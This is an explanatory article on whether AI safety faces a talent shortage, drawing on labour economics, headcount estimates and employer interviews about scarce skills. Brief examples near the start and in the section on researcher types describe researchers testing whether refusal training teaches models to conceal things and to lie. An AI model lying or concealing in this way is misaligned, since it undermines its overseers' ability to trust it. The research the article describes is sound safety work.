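# Talent shortages in AI safety, multi-agent systems and secure software

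## What counts as AI safety work, and what is a talent shortage?

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Employers in the field often say they lack experienced people, but they turn away thousands of applicants. Whether this is a shortage depends on how the word is defined. Economists have argued about the definition since the 1950s, when many Americans feared their country was running out of engineers, and the most useful definitions still come from that dispute.

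### The work and who pays for it

A researcher at a frontier lab (a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models) suspects that a method for training models to refuse harmful requests also teaches them to conceal things. She trains two copies of a small model, one with the method and one without, tests both in several hundred situations where a lie would help, and counts how often each one lies. She spends much of her week checking whether any difference is real or comes from how she worded the prompts.

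Outside evaluators are organisations that test AI models independently of the developer. An engineer at one of them builds the tests. A test might be a simulated company network that a model has to break into, with software that runs the model hundreds of times, records each step and scores the result. Most of this is ordinary software engineering, but the engineer has to know models well enough to see when a low score comes from a fault in the test.

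AI security is the usual name for protecting models, their weights and the systems around them from theft, tampering and attack. Weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To protect them, a security engineer decides which people and machines may read the files, watches for unusual transfers and looks for flaws in the surrounding systems.

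A policy specialist in a government department drafts the rule specifying which incidents developers must report, reads the companies' safety plans and explains to a minister what they can and cannot conclude from a test result.

The employers are also varied. Frontier labs have their own safety and security teams. Nonprofits do research, test models and campaign. Universities employ professors and doctoral students, and some governments have set up technical institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Funders, many of them philanthropic, pay for nonprofit and academic work and hire specialists to decide which grants to make.

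The field of AI safety has no clear boundary. *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and wants more people to work on these risks, lists career paths in technical research, AI security, governance and grantmaking, but also in advocacy, AI hardware and field-building, which means bringing people into the field, training them and connecting them with employers and funders. An older guide, *AI safety researcher career review*, also says there is value in people who understand safety joining AI teams that have another focus. Safety organisations hire support staff too. In 2026 *Jobs*, a job board for the field, advertised for a research programme coordinator at Constellation, an executive operations assistant at FAR AI and a head of communications at the Center for AI Safety, all of which are nonprofits. Anyone counting the field's workers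 has to choose whether to treat such posts as safety work, and that choice affects the total.

### Why wanting more staff is not enough

Almost every employer would like more good people than it has. *How to Define Labour Shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, compares this with the market for Ferraris. Many people want a Ferrari and don't own one, but there is no shortage, because anyone willing to pay the price can get one.

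A more serious version of the complaint is about what society needs. *Demand and Supply* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) gives the example of a country that decides it should have ten per cent more engineers than a hostile power. Blank and Stigler set this kind of shortage aside because nobody agreed on how to decide what society needs, though they accepted that such a shortage might matter a great deal. People who describe a shortage in AI safety often mean this kind. They argue that the world needs more safety researchers because the risks are grave and time is short.

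A need for workers does not by itself create jobs. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, distinguish five senses of "shortage", including falling behind competitors and falling short of national needs. They point out that only unmet market demand tends to correct itself, because it leads employers to raise pay and attract more people. Where nobody funds the work, a policymaker can see a shortage while a young scientist looking for a job sees a discouraging surplus. Both descriptions could fit AI safety at the same time.

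### Empty posts and relative pay

The simplest market definition of a shortage is the number of vacancies that employers cannot fill at the going wage. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) describes firms that would hire more workers "than they can find at the wage they are currently paying". Such a shortage normally ends as pay rises, employers drop some of the posts, and more people apply. It lasts if something holds pay down, as wage controls did in the Second World War. A government institute on a civil-service pay scale is in a similar position today, and so is a nonprofit whose grant fixes its salaries.

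Blank and Stigler used salaries, rather than vacancy counts, to test for a shortage of engineers. They reasoned that if supply grows more slowly than demand at recent salaries, salaries must rise, and faster than in other occupations. They compared median engineering salaries in the United States from 1929 to 1954 with what other people earned. Engineers' salaries fell by about a third relative to the average employee's between 1929 and the early 1950s, and by 40 per cent relative to physicians' by 1951. Engineers' starting pay rose by 51.5 per cent between 1950 and 1956, after the Korean War broke out, but starting pay for college graduates in all fields rose by 49.4 per cent. Blank and Stigler concluded that there had been no substantial shortage and that, if anything, the supply of engineers had become increasingly ample.

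The result depends on a competitive market, and they checked that engineers had one. Engineers changed jobs fairly often, and the largest private firm employed only about 2 per cent of them, so no single employer could keep salaries down. AI safety would probably fail the same check, because the field is small and a few labs and funders have a great deal of influence over salaries.

### The dynamic shortage

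Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, looked at the same profession and came to a different view. They had worked with Armen Alchian on a study for the RAND Corporation, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (1958), on what a shortage could mean. They concluded that a shortage can arise when demand keeps moving faster than pay and training can adjust. Freeman and Salzman cite the American effort to overtake the Soviet Union in space as the sort of rapid shift Arrow and Capron had in mind.

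Demand for workers may jump, for example because a lab doubles its safety team. At first, employers notice only that hiring has become slower. Managers have to realise that the salary on offer no longer fills the post, then get approval for a higher one; Köllő and colleagues add that long-term contracts slow this down further. Once pay rises, people elsewhere have to hear about it and decide to move, and those without the training need years to acquire it. These delays would pass if demand stayed constant. But if it rises again in the meantime, a salary that would have filled last year's posts is too low to fill this year's, and the shortage persists even as pay rises. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, stresses that on this account shortages are a normal part of adjustment, not a sign that the market has broken down.

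Arrow put the idea into equations. Let *X* be the shortage (demand minus supply) and *p* the wage. Pay rises in proportion to the shortage:

d*p*/d*t* = *kX*

Here *k* is how quickly employers react. Suppose that demand at any given wage grows by *e* posts a year, and that each unit of extra pay reduces the shortage by *s* posts, partly by attracting workers and partly by leading employers to cut posts. For a single market, Arrow's solution for many connected markets reduces to a shortage that starts at zero and levels off at *e*/(*ks*), while pay ends up rising by *e*/*s* a year. How quickly employers react therefore affects the number of unfilled posts but not the eventual rate of pay growth.

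In an example with invented numbers, a field starts with every post filled. Employers then open 100 new posts a year, and every extra $1,000 of pay reduces the number of empty posts by five. Each year, slow employers raise pay by $100 for each post that was empty at the start, while quick employers raise it by $200.

| Year (invented figures) | Slow employers: pay rise | Slow employers: posts empty at year's end | Quick employers: pay rise | Quick employers: posts empty at year's end |
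|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 100 | $0 | 100 |
| 2 | $10,000 | 150 | $20,000 | 100 |
| 3 | $15,000 | 175 | $20,000 | 100 |
| 4 | $17,500 | 188 | $20,000 | 100 |
| 5 | $18,750 | 194 | $20,000 | 100 |
| Long run | $20,000 | 200 | $20,000 | 100 |

In the long run, an observer could not tell the two cases apart from pay growth alone, even though one has twice as many empty posts. If the slow employers stopped opening new posts after year 5, their gap would halve every year.

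Arrow found that when workers can move between occupations, rising demand in one will usually raise pay in all of them. Many AI safety researchers could also do other machine-learning work, so their pay can rise because developers want more engineers to build products, even if no one has opened a new safety post.

### From shortage to glut

Long training can also turn a shortage into a glut. Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) gave the standard account, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) goes through it stage by stage. The creation of NASA in 1958 raises demand for engineers. Hardly any new engineers are available at first, so pay jumps, and employers complain of a shortage for about four years. The high pay attracts students, who graduate together, and employers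 will hire all of them only at lower pay. People then talk of a glut, fewer students enrol, and four years later engineers are scarce again. This cycle traces a cobweb shape on a supply-and-demand diagram. Pay in the glut may fall below its level before the shortage, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015).

Two equations carry Freeman's model, in the form that Syverson reports:

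enrolment = *a*₁ × engineers' starting pay − *a*₂ × pay in other professions + *a*₃ × last year's enrolment

starting pay = −*c*₀ × new graduates + *c*₁ × research spending + *c*₂ × output of durable goods

Students respond to the pay they see when they choose a course, and a large graduating class lowers that pay for the students who follow. Freeman's earlier version of the model fitted American data from 1948 to 1967 closely, with an R² (the share of variation an equation accounts for) of around 0.9.

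The cobweb cycle fits engineers well, but it does not occur in every profession. Syverson describes a study by Peter Pashigian that found no cobweb among American lawyers, who also train for years, because supply responded too slowly to produce one. Students who look ahead will dampen the swings, and so will workers who can enter without long training. The National Academy of Engineering gives the example of skilled immigrants, who can arrive within about a year. Demand may also grow fast enough to absorb the graduates and prevent a glut.

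In the invented example with slow employers, suppose the high pay of year 5 leads 150 extra students to begin a four-year course. If employers keep opening 100 posts a year, about 200 posts would be empty at the end of year 9 without the extra graduates, and about 50 with them. If employers instead stop opening posts after year 5, only about 12 are still empty when the same students graduate, and about 138 of them find no job at the current pay. Because of delays like this, Butz and colleagues warn that a government spending money to attract students into a science must keep doing so for at least eight to ten years, or it harms the people who trusted it.

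### Signs of a shortage

Unfilled posts are the most direct evidence of a shortage. They show that employers want people and have not hired them on the terms offered, but the reason may be low pay rather than a lack of suitable people. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* also warns against treating difficulty in hiring as proof of a shortage that will last for years. Any labour market has both vacancies and job-seekers, because matching them takes time and many do not fit. Employers may therefore reject many applicants and still face a shortage of a particular skill. Employers' complaints are weaker evidence than vacancies. In Hungary, Köllő and colleagues report, more than 80 per cent of industrial firms complained of a shortage while vacancies came to barely 2 per cent. Some of these firms paid below the market rate, though others may have stopped advertising posts they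 did not expect to fill.

Rising pay is harder to dismiss as evidence of a shortage, because it costs the employer money. Starting salaries are the best place to look for it because newcomers are mobile and employers have to compete for them, as Folk (1966) explains in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*. Pay has to be compared with pay for other work, and for AI safety the choice of comparison may decide the answer. Safety salaries could rise much faster than university salaries but only as fast as those of other machine-learning engineers. Even a clear relative rise doesn't show how many people are missing. Flat pay is weak evidence against a shortage where a grant or a civil-service scale sets salaries.

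A search that takes longer than it used to suggests that suitable candidates have become scarcer or employers choosier, but its length alone doesn't show which. There is no agreed number of weeks after which a long search indicates a shortage. The useful comparison is between searches for the same post, at the same standard and relative pay, in different years.

Work left undone is the sign of a talent shortage closest to what worries people in AI safety, and the easiest to misread. An evaluator may turn down a request to test a model because it lacks money for another salary, enough computing power, or a manager who can take on more. If it has the money, has offered what rival employers pay and still has nobody able to run the test, a talent shortage is a good explanation.

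## How many people work on AI safety?

Official statistics have no category for AI safety, so anyone counting the people who work on it has to build a list. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, McAleese (2025) listed every organisation he could find, estimated how many people at each worked on safety and added up the estimates. He counted about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. His 2022 count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

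### How McAleese counted

McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visited their websites himself. To estimate staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and what each group had published. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

The technical list has 70 organisations. Three had closed by 2025, and the rest had a total of 604 FTEs. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, an outside evaluator, with 31. More than half of the organisations listed have five FTEs or fewer, and a few are single researchers. With groups this small, one wrong guess would barely change the total, but consistently guessing low would make it substantially too low.

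The organisations in the non-technical table have 489 FTEs in total and are more varied. They include the European AI Office (50), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the campaign group Pause AI (20).

### How fast the field has grown

Taken at face value, the totals for 2022 and 2025 imply that technical work grew by 26 per cent a year and non-technical work by 71 per cent. McAleese also fitted curves to his lists for the whole period from 2010 to 2025, and these gave lower rates, 21 per cent for technical FTEs and about 30 per cent for non-technical ones. (The second is an odd figure, because he fitted a straight line, and a straight line has no constant percentage rate.)

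Part of the difference comes from the longer period, but more comes from a change of method. For his 2022 graph, McAleese assumed that each organisation started with about one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. The new graph therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety FTEs in 2010, when the company was new. It also shows about 50 people in the field in 2015. A reader who remembered the field at that time thought it had at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

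The new method also doesn't show hiring by existing organisations. If Anthropic's safety team doubles, its entry for every past year doubles too, so the growth rate barely changes. The total rises from one year to the next only when somebody founds a new organisation.

Adding up the entries on the 2025 lists that already existed in 2022 shows how much the change matters.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
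|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, McAleese's published totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical, 2025 list used for both years | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Non-technical, McAleese's published totals | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Non-technical, 2025 list used for both years | 294 | 489 | 18% |

Just over half of the apparent growth in non-technical work, 205 of 400 FTEs, disappears when the same list is used for both years. For example, McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, at about four people in 2022, after a reader objected to a higher figure. In 2025 he put it at 25, though nobody had suggested that its safety work had grown sixfold.

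For technical work, the true rate is probably near the two in the table. The 16 per cent figure is too low if existing organisations hired after 2022, as many surely did, and the 26 per cent figure is too high if the 2022 count missed organisations that already existed. The two totals also don't cover quite the same people. The 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, other academics and people on training programmes, while the 2025 list includes hardly any.

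The 2025 list also shows growth slowing, from about 42 per cent a year between 2019 and 2022 to 16 per cent afterwards. When one reader suggested that growth had begun to level off, McAleese replied that the list could not yet include organisations founded later in 2025. That can explain only the last few months of the slowdown. A more likely reason is that much of the recent growth has happened inside older organisations, where his method cannot detect it.

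Another reader compared the 21 per cent figure with data on researchers who make AI more capable, whose numbers seemed to be growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. The comparison is weak because the safety figure leaves out growth within organisations, but if both figures were right, safety would be a shrinking share of AI research.

### Who is missing from the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the most basic objection. He argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do safety research in university departments and companies that never use the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods, meaning ways of making models behave as their developers intend.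 His count leaves that person out, but should include them as half an FTE.

The same critic said the list put his own group at 10 FTEs when the right number was about 18. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. Other readers named more organisations, and McAleese said he had not come across them and would work on adding them.

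Other errors made the total too high. The first version listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice, which McAleese corrected. A member of the Leverhulme Centre wrote that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks from advanced AI, and expected the same of other institutes with a broad remit. On balance, the readers thought the total was too low. Their examples support this for technical work, but the non-technical total could be too high or too low.

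Readers particularly doubted McAleese's estimates for the frontier labs, which were 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so low, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had based his estimates on the labs' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He accepted that he might have underestimated labs that were growing quickly, and that staff who work on safety some of the time could add up to a large number.

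One reader used McAleese's own revisions to estimate how many people his count misses. In 2022 McAleese believed that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 his figure for 2016 was over 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the latest must be missing people too, and that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. That would put the technical total for 2025 at between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that his change of method had also raised the figures for earlier years. The change of method weakens the reader's argument considerably, since Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs in 2016 come from an assumption, not from the discovery of overlooked researchers. The upper end of the reader's range therefore looks too high, though the count very likely misses some people.

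### A second count of the labs

In a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) gave a "rough estimate" of staffing at the leading AI companies. She counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column.

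The column does not define a safety role, according to Mentat, and Olson did not disclose how she counted. Companies use "safety" in several job titles, including those of alignment researchers and of the trust-and-safety staff who deal with users' abuse of a product. A count that includes trust-and-safety staff covers much more than the work McAleese had in mind.

McAleese's lists have 105 FTEs at these companies, 85 technical and 20 in governance, with no entry for xAI. Olson's figure is 373, about three and a half times as high. About two-thirds of the gap comes from OpenAI, where Mentat reports around 200 safety staff and McAleese lists 25. The counts are only six months apart, so hiring can hardly explain the difference. Either McAleese missed most of OpenAI's safety staff or Olson's figure includes many people he would have excluded, and without her definition it is unclear how much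 each contributes. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 would raise his overall total from about 1,100 to about 1,370.

The percentage is even harder to interpret than the count because it also depends on how many other people the companies employ. Evans (2026), in a technology newsletter published days after the column, cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4 per cent to 2.5 per cent, even if none of them left and no safety vacancy went unfilled.

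### The wider AI workforce

The thousand or so people working on AI safety are few compared with the number developing AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimated in June 2026 that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development. That is roughly 860 for each technical FTE on McAleese's list, even though his list covers the whole world.

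CSET defined AI work more carefully than anyone has defined AI safety work. Earlier counts relied on job titles or listed skills, so they mixed people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs or whose tasks AI may change. CSET counted only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI. It trained a classifier to recognise such jobs in American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, then estimated the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. Its estimate was well below previous ones. It still includes people who fine-tune and deploy existing systems, and most of them are not researchers, so they are a poor match for the people on McAleese's technical list.

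Researchers are a closer comparison. Ma and Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, covers people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, or about 43 for each technical safety FTE. This ratio is also rough, because an author may be a student who contributed to one paper, and some authors are themselves safety researchers. But it is a twentieth of the ratio that CSET's figure gives, so writers can make the field look tiny or just small by choosing which comparison to use.

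The Carnegie study is more useful for showing where these people are. Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the authors, about 40 per cent of the total, and took the country of a person's undergraduate degree as their origin. In 2025, 57 per cent had earned that degree in China, up 11 percentage points since 2022, and 13 per cent in the United States. Among those with Chinese first degrees, 69 per cent now work in China, up from 57 per cent three years earlier. The United States still gains more researchers than it loses, but 41 per cent of all the authors traced were working in China and 34 per cent in the United States.

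By contrast, McAleese's technical list has only one entry at a Chinese institution, a group of 10 at Peking University, which is less than 2 per cent of the total. Peking University is also the top institution in Carnegie's ranking. Chinese researchers may do much less safety work than their numbers would suggest. But the researcher who complained about missing Chinese groups could name one, and a list built from web searches and the organisations its compiler already knows will tend to miss people who publish and recruit in another language. An employer who used such a list to decide where to recruit would overlook the country where the largest share of leading AI researchers now work.

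### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements give some indication of how many people employers want beyond those already in work. In a press release of 1 October 2026, LinkedIn said that AI safety roles had increased by 91 per cent in a year. In an August release, it said that all AI job postings in the United States had roughly doubled since 2023, which works out at about 26 per cent a year. On these figures, demand for safety staff is growing much faster than demand for AI staff in general.

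The October release, which was mainly meant to promote LinkedIn's recruiting software, does not define an AI safety role or give the initial number of advertisements. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same figure, describes a broad field that includes technical researchers and engineers who reduce risks, as well as analysts and policy specialists. Its examples include an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules on matters such as child protection and a Google strategist for child and family safety, neither of whom would necessarily appear on McAleese's lists. If LinkedIn's category is this broad, the 91 per cent growth could come largely from companies hiring people to keep their AI products within the rules, with little change in demand for alignment researchers.

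Job advertisements also miss some of the demand. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board, that they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but they may not advertise these jobs publicly, according to its article *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Over the year it reviewed, 80,000 Hours also saw fewer safety-related postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. These changes may reflect the companies' plans, or only how they prefer to recruit.

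### What the numbers can support

A reasonable range for the field in late 2026 is 1,000 to 2,000 FTEs worldwide. The lower figure is McAleese's total of 1,100, minus some people at broad institutes who work on other subjects, with no growth since. The upper figure is based on the largest undercount his reader suggested, which would bring the 2025 total to 1,700, plus a year's growth at 17 per cent, the combined rate for both lists. The range is a judgement based on flawed counts, not a statistical confidence interval. It also leaves out most people who do safety work part of the time or under another name, and there could be many of them.

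McAleese and his readers argued about whether 2,000 people would be enough. One reader compared his totals with the number of jobs devoted to climate change and found them puny. McAleese preferred to compare technical projects with a single aim. His figures, which he got from ChatGPT with web search, were about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 scientists and engineers for the ITER fusion experiment. He concluded from them that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He also cited two extremes, the Apollo programme with about 400,000 FTEs and the law of universal gravitation with one, to show how little can be concluded from such comparisons. The reader replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. That argument is about what society needs, the sense of "shortage" that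 Blank and Stigler set aside.

A headcount cannot show a shortage in the market sense, because it counts only filled posts. Suppose that 1,500 people work on AI safety. If employers can fund exactly 1,500 posts at current pay, there is no shortage, however small the field is. If they can fund 2,000 but cannot fill the other 500, there is a shortage. The headcount is the same in both cases, and its growth rate could be too.

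## Which skills and levels of experience are scarcest?

Most of the evidence on which workers employers lack comes from asking employers, because a headcount doesn't show this. Much of it comes from MATS, a programme in Berkeley, California, that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months. MATS collects this evidence to learn what kind of people to train.

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, for 30 minutes to two hours each. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy specialists, and promised them all anonymity. The report presents a consensus and rarely gives the number of people who held a particular view. It leaves out governance organisations because too few took part.

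MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, choosing the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. The report also covers governance, but draws on fewer interviews for it. Both studies show what some well-placed employers wanted, but neither measured vacancies or pay.

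### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 report sorts researchers into three types and notes that experienced people often fit more than one. Connectors create new research agendas, usually from a theory of how advanced AI could go wrong. For example, a Connector might argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests could also teach it to conceal things, and then work out how to detect it. Iterators run the experiments for an agenda like this, using each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers manage the people and projects and explain the work to outsiders. They know enough to follow the research but don't usually come up with the ideas.

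| Employer in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with under 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already had the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
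| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors | Funders preferred work on existing agendas |

Universities also wanted Iterators most, but they rated Connectors more highly than labs and small organisations did.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for labs. His team considered managers its most important hire, and had struggled to find one who had worked in research or engineering, liked managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Most of those vacancies are for Iterators, but the Amplifiers have to be hired first. "Scarcest" can therefore mean the job with the most openings or the job that holds up hiring for the others, and the 2024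 rankings do not always make clear which.

The types also differ in how easily employers can find them outside AI safety. Good managers and communicators are common in the wider labour market, but too few were moving into it. An Iterator from another field may need six months or more of extra training. Connectors are the slowest to develop, because they learn mainly by arguing about AI safety with experts, who have little time. Even so, employers didn't report a shortage of Connectors. Plenty of applicants wanted the role, though one interviewee complained that many "idea guys" did not have very good ideas.

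By late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but expected more of them. Teichman said that labs now wanted people who were part Connector and part Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments without constant guidance. Demand for Amplifiers had also grown, especially those who could run projects across several organisations or turn technical work into policy. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments.

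That forecast deserves less weight than what employers said about their current needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. An employer may also value Connectors without opening a post for one, since most small organisations were founded by a Connector.

### Research and production posts at the labs

The second study also separates two kinds of technical safety job at frontier labs. Researchers test new ideas, often on small models. Production engineers take the ideas that work and add them to the models customers use. For example, if a research team finds a training step that makes a model refuse to help with cyberattacks, a production engineer has to add it to the next model without making that model refuse ordinary security questions or write worse code.

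MATS says that nobody can practise this outside a frontier lab, and that it takes the skills of a senior software engineer with years in industry. Labs mostly fill production posts from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders have a better chance of a research post, especially if they specialise in an area such as testing language models. But lab research also involves a lot of engineering. According to the 2024 report, many developers would struggle in a lab's enormous codebase, and the Anthropic researcher said one of his team's best-known papers would have been impossible without research engineers.

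A lab can therefore be short of safety staff and still have little use for most people who train as safety researchers. MATS's account is plausible, but it is based on a handful of anonymous interviews. The labs' own vacancy figures would be better evidence.

### People who can work without supervision

For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, interviewed hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers struggled most to find people who cared about the risks and could take charge of a piece of work on their own. They wanted engineers who could turn a vague request into a working system, and research leads who could take a study from the first question to publication. Few people have five years' experience in AI safety, so the managers would accept a strong record in similar work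 elsewhere.

In research, the ability to work alone depends largely on research taste, which MATS calls perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. Some employers said that a three-month project was often too short even to tell whether someone had it, because a newcomer may do well only under close supervision. Senior researchers are also valuable as supervisors, and a shortage of them limits how many juniors an organisation can take.

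Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion after collecting available posts and documents on hiring from a period of about three years. According to Zurek, the field trains plenty of junior researchers but lacks senior ones, and may also need more AI security specialists. Zurek, who had been around the field for four months, warned that the review relied heavily on MATS and on staff at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

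These sources are less independent than they look. Coefficient Giving supports both MATS and 80,000 Hours. Ryan Kidd of MATS managed the first MATS study, advised on the second and commented on a draft of Zurek's review. The interviews were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many managers spoke to both MATS and BlueDot. The organisations also have something to gain, since MATS and BlueDot train people for the field and Coefficient Giving is trying to hire. The finding about senior researchers is still probably right, because hiring managers had little reason to exaggerate their difficulties in a private interview.

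### Research managers

A research manager helps researchers plan their projects, comments on drafts and steps in when the work stalls. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* describes days spent talking to fellows and their mentors about what each project needs. The job title covers different work at different employers, as *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* warns, but in all of these jobs, wanting to help people matters more than wanting to do research.

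80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The job requires management experience and some knowledge of the research, but people with that knowledge usually want to do research themselves. A manager needn't be an outstanding researcher, so project managers and executive coaches could do the job well. The article's main source is one leader in the field, though 80,000 Hours had heard much the same from others. About 18 months after the first MATS report, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the easiest gain available in field-building.

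The Anthropic team's difficulty in finding a manager and the growing organisations' requests in 2024 are better evidence, because they come from employers with posts to fill. But employers can make a job hard to fill by asking for too much in one person. In the exchange about Anthropic, yams predicted that the company would relax its requirements if the shortage of managers became serious enough. Google DeepMind had already separated managing people from leading research, which replaces one very demanding job with two that more people can do.

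### Senior operations staff

*Scaling organisations making AI go well*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill in two surveys of AI safety organisations, one its own and one by a grantmaker. These posts include chief operating officers, who set up hiring, pay and management systems, and chiefs of staff, who take work off a chief executive. One employer had more trouble finding programme managers than researchers, because fewer people were interested.

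Management skills are common, but employers struggle to find managers who also have knowledge of AI safety, which people in the field call "context". A chief operating officer may have to decide how fast to spend a grant if the organisation thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, or which partners would damage its reputation. People outside the field find it hard to learn to make such decisions, or to show that they can. Experienced managers also have less time than students for courses and conferences.

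Zurek interviewed five senior operations professionals and found that organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but want programme managers who already know it. Candidates for senior posts tend to be either committed juniors or experienced people with little attachment to the mission.

Low pay does not explain every vacancy. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a chief of staff at $220,000 to $345,000 a year (*Chief of Staff*, 2026). The evidence that these posts are hard to fill is fairly good, since it includes two surveys. The evidence that they all require so much context is weaker, because it comes mostly from the people who set the requirement.

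### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which projects a funder should pay for, look for people to start new ones, and advise the people they fund. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety, as Zurek reports.

AI safety grantmakers need good judgement of both projects and people, often with little information. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives the example of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since had anger-management training. A grantmaker has to decide how much that should count. Little formal training is available, and outsiders can't easily study past decisions because much of the work is confidential. 80,000 Hours thinks the field needs dozens more grantmakers because it expects donations to grow quickly.

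Funders have found it hard to hire grantmakers. In 2026, Coefficient Giving set out to recruit more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists, and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained". On another recruitment page, which reflects an earlier or smaller need, it said that its technical AI safety team had only three grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote that it routinely hired fewer people than planned and had extended its deadline because too few had applied. These posts are funded but lack suitable candidates, which is much closer to a shortage in the market sense than a general wish for more staff.

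One reader doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If organisations average ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the headcount was probably too low, and that much of the job was bringing in people who did not yet work in the field. The reader was not convinced, and suggested that some grantmakers should do direct work instead.

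How many grantmakers a funder needs depends partly on how it works. Coefficient Giving has been moving towards designing new projects and finding founders for them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. The writer Scott Alexander pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and then gives away millions. Muehlhauser wondered whether the decisions would be the same with more time. A funder willing to accept quicker decisions would need fewer people.

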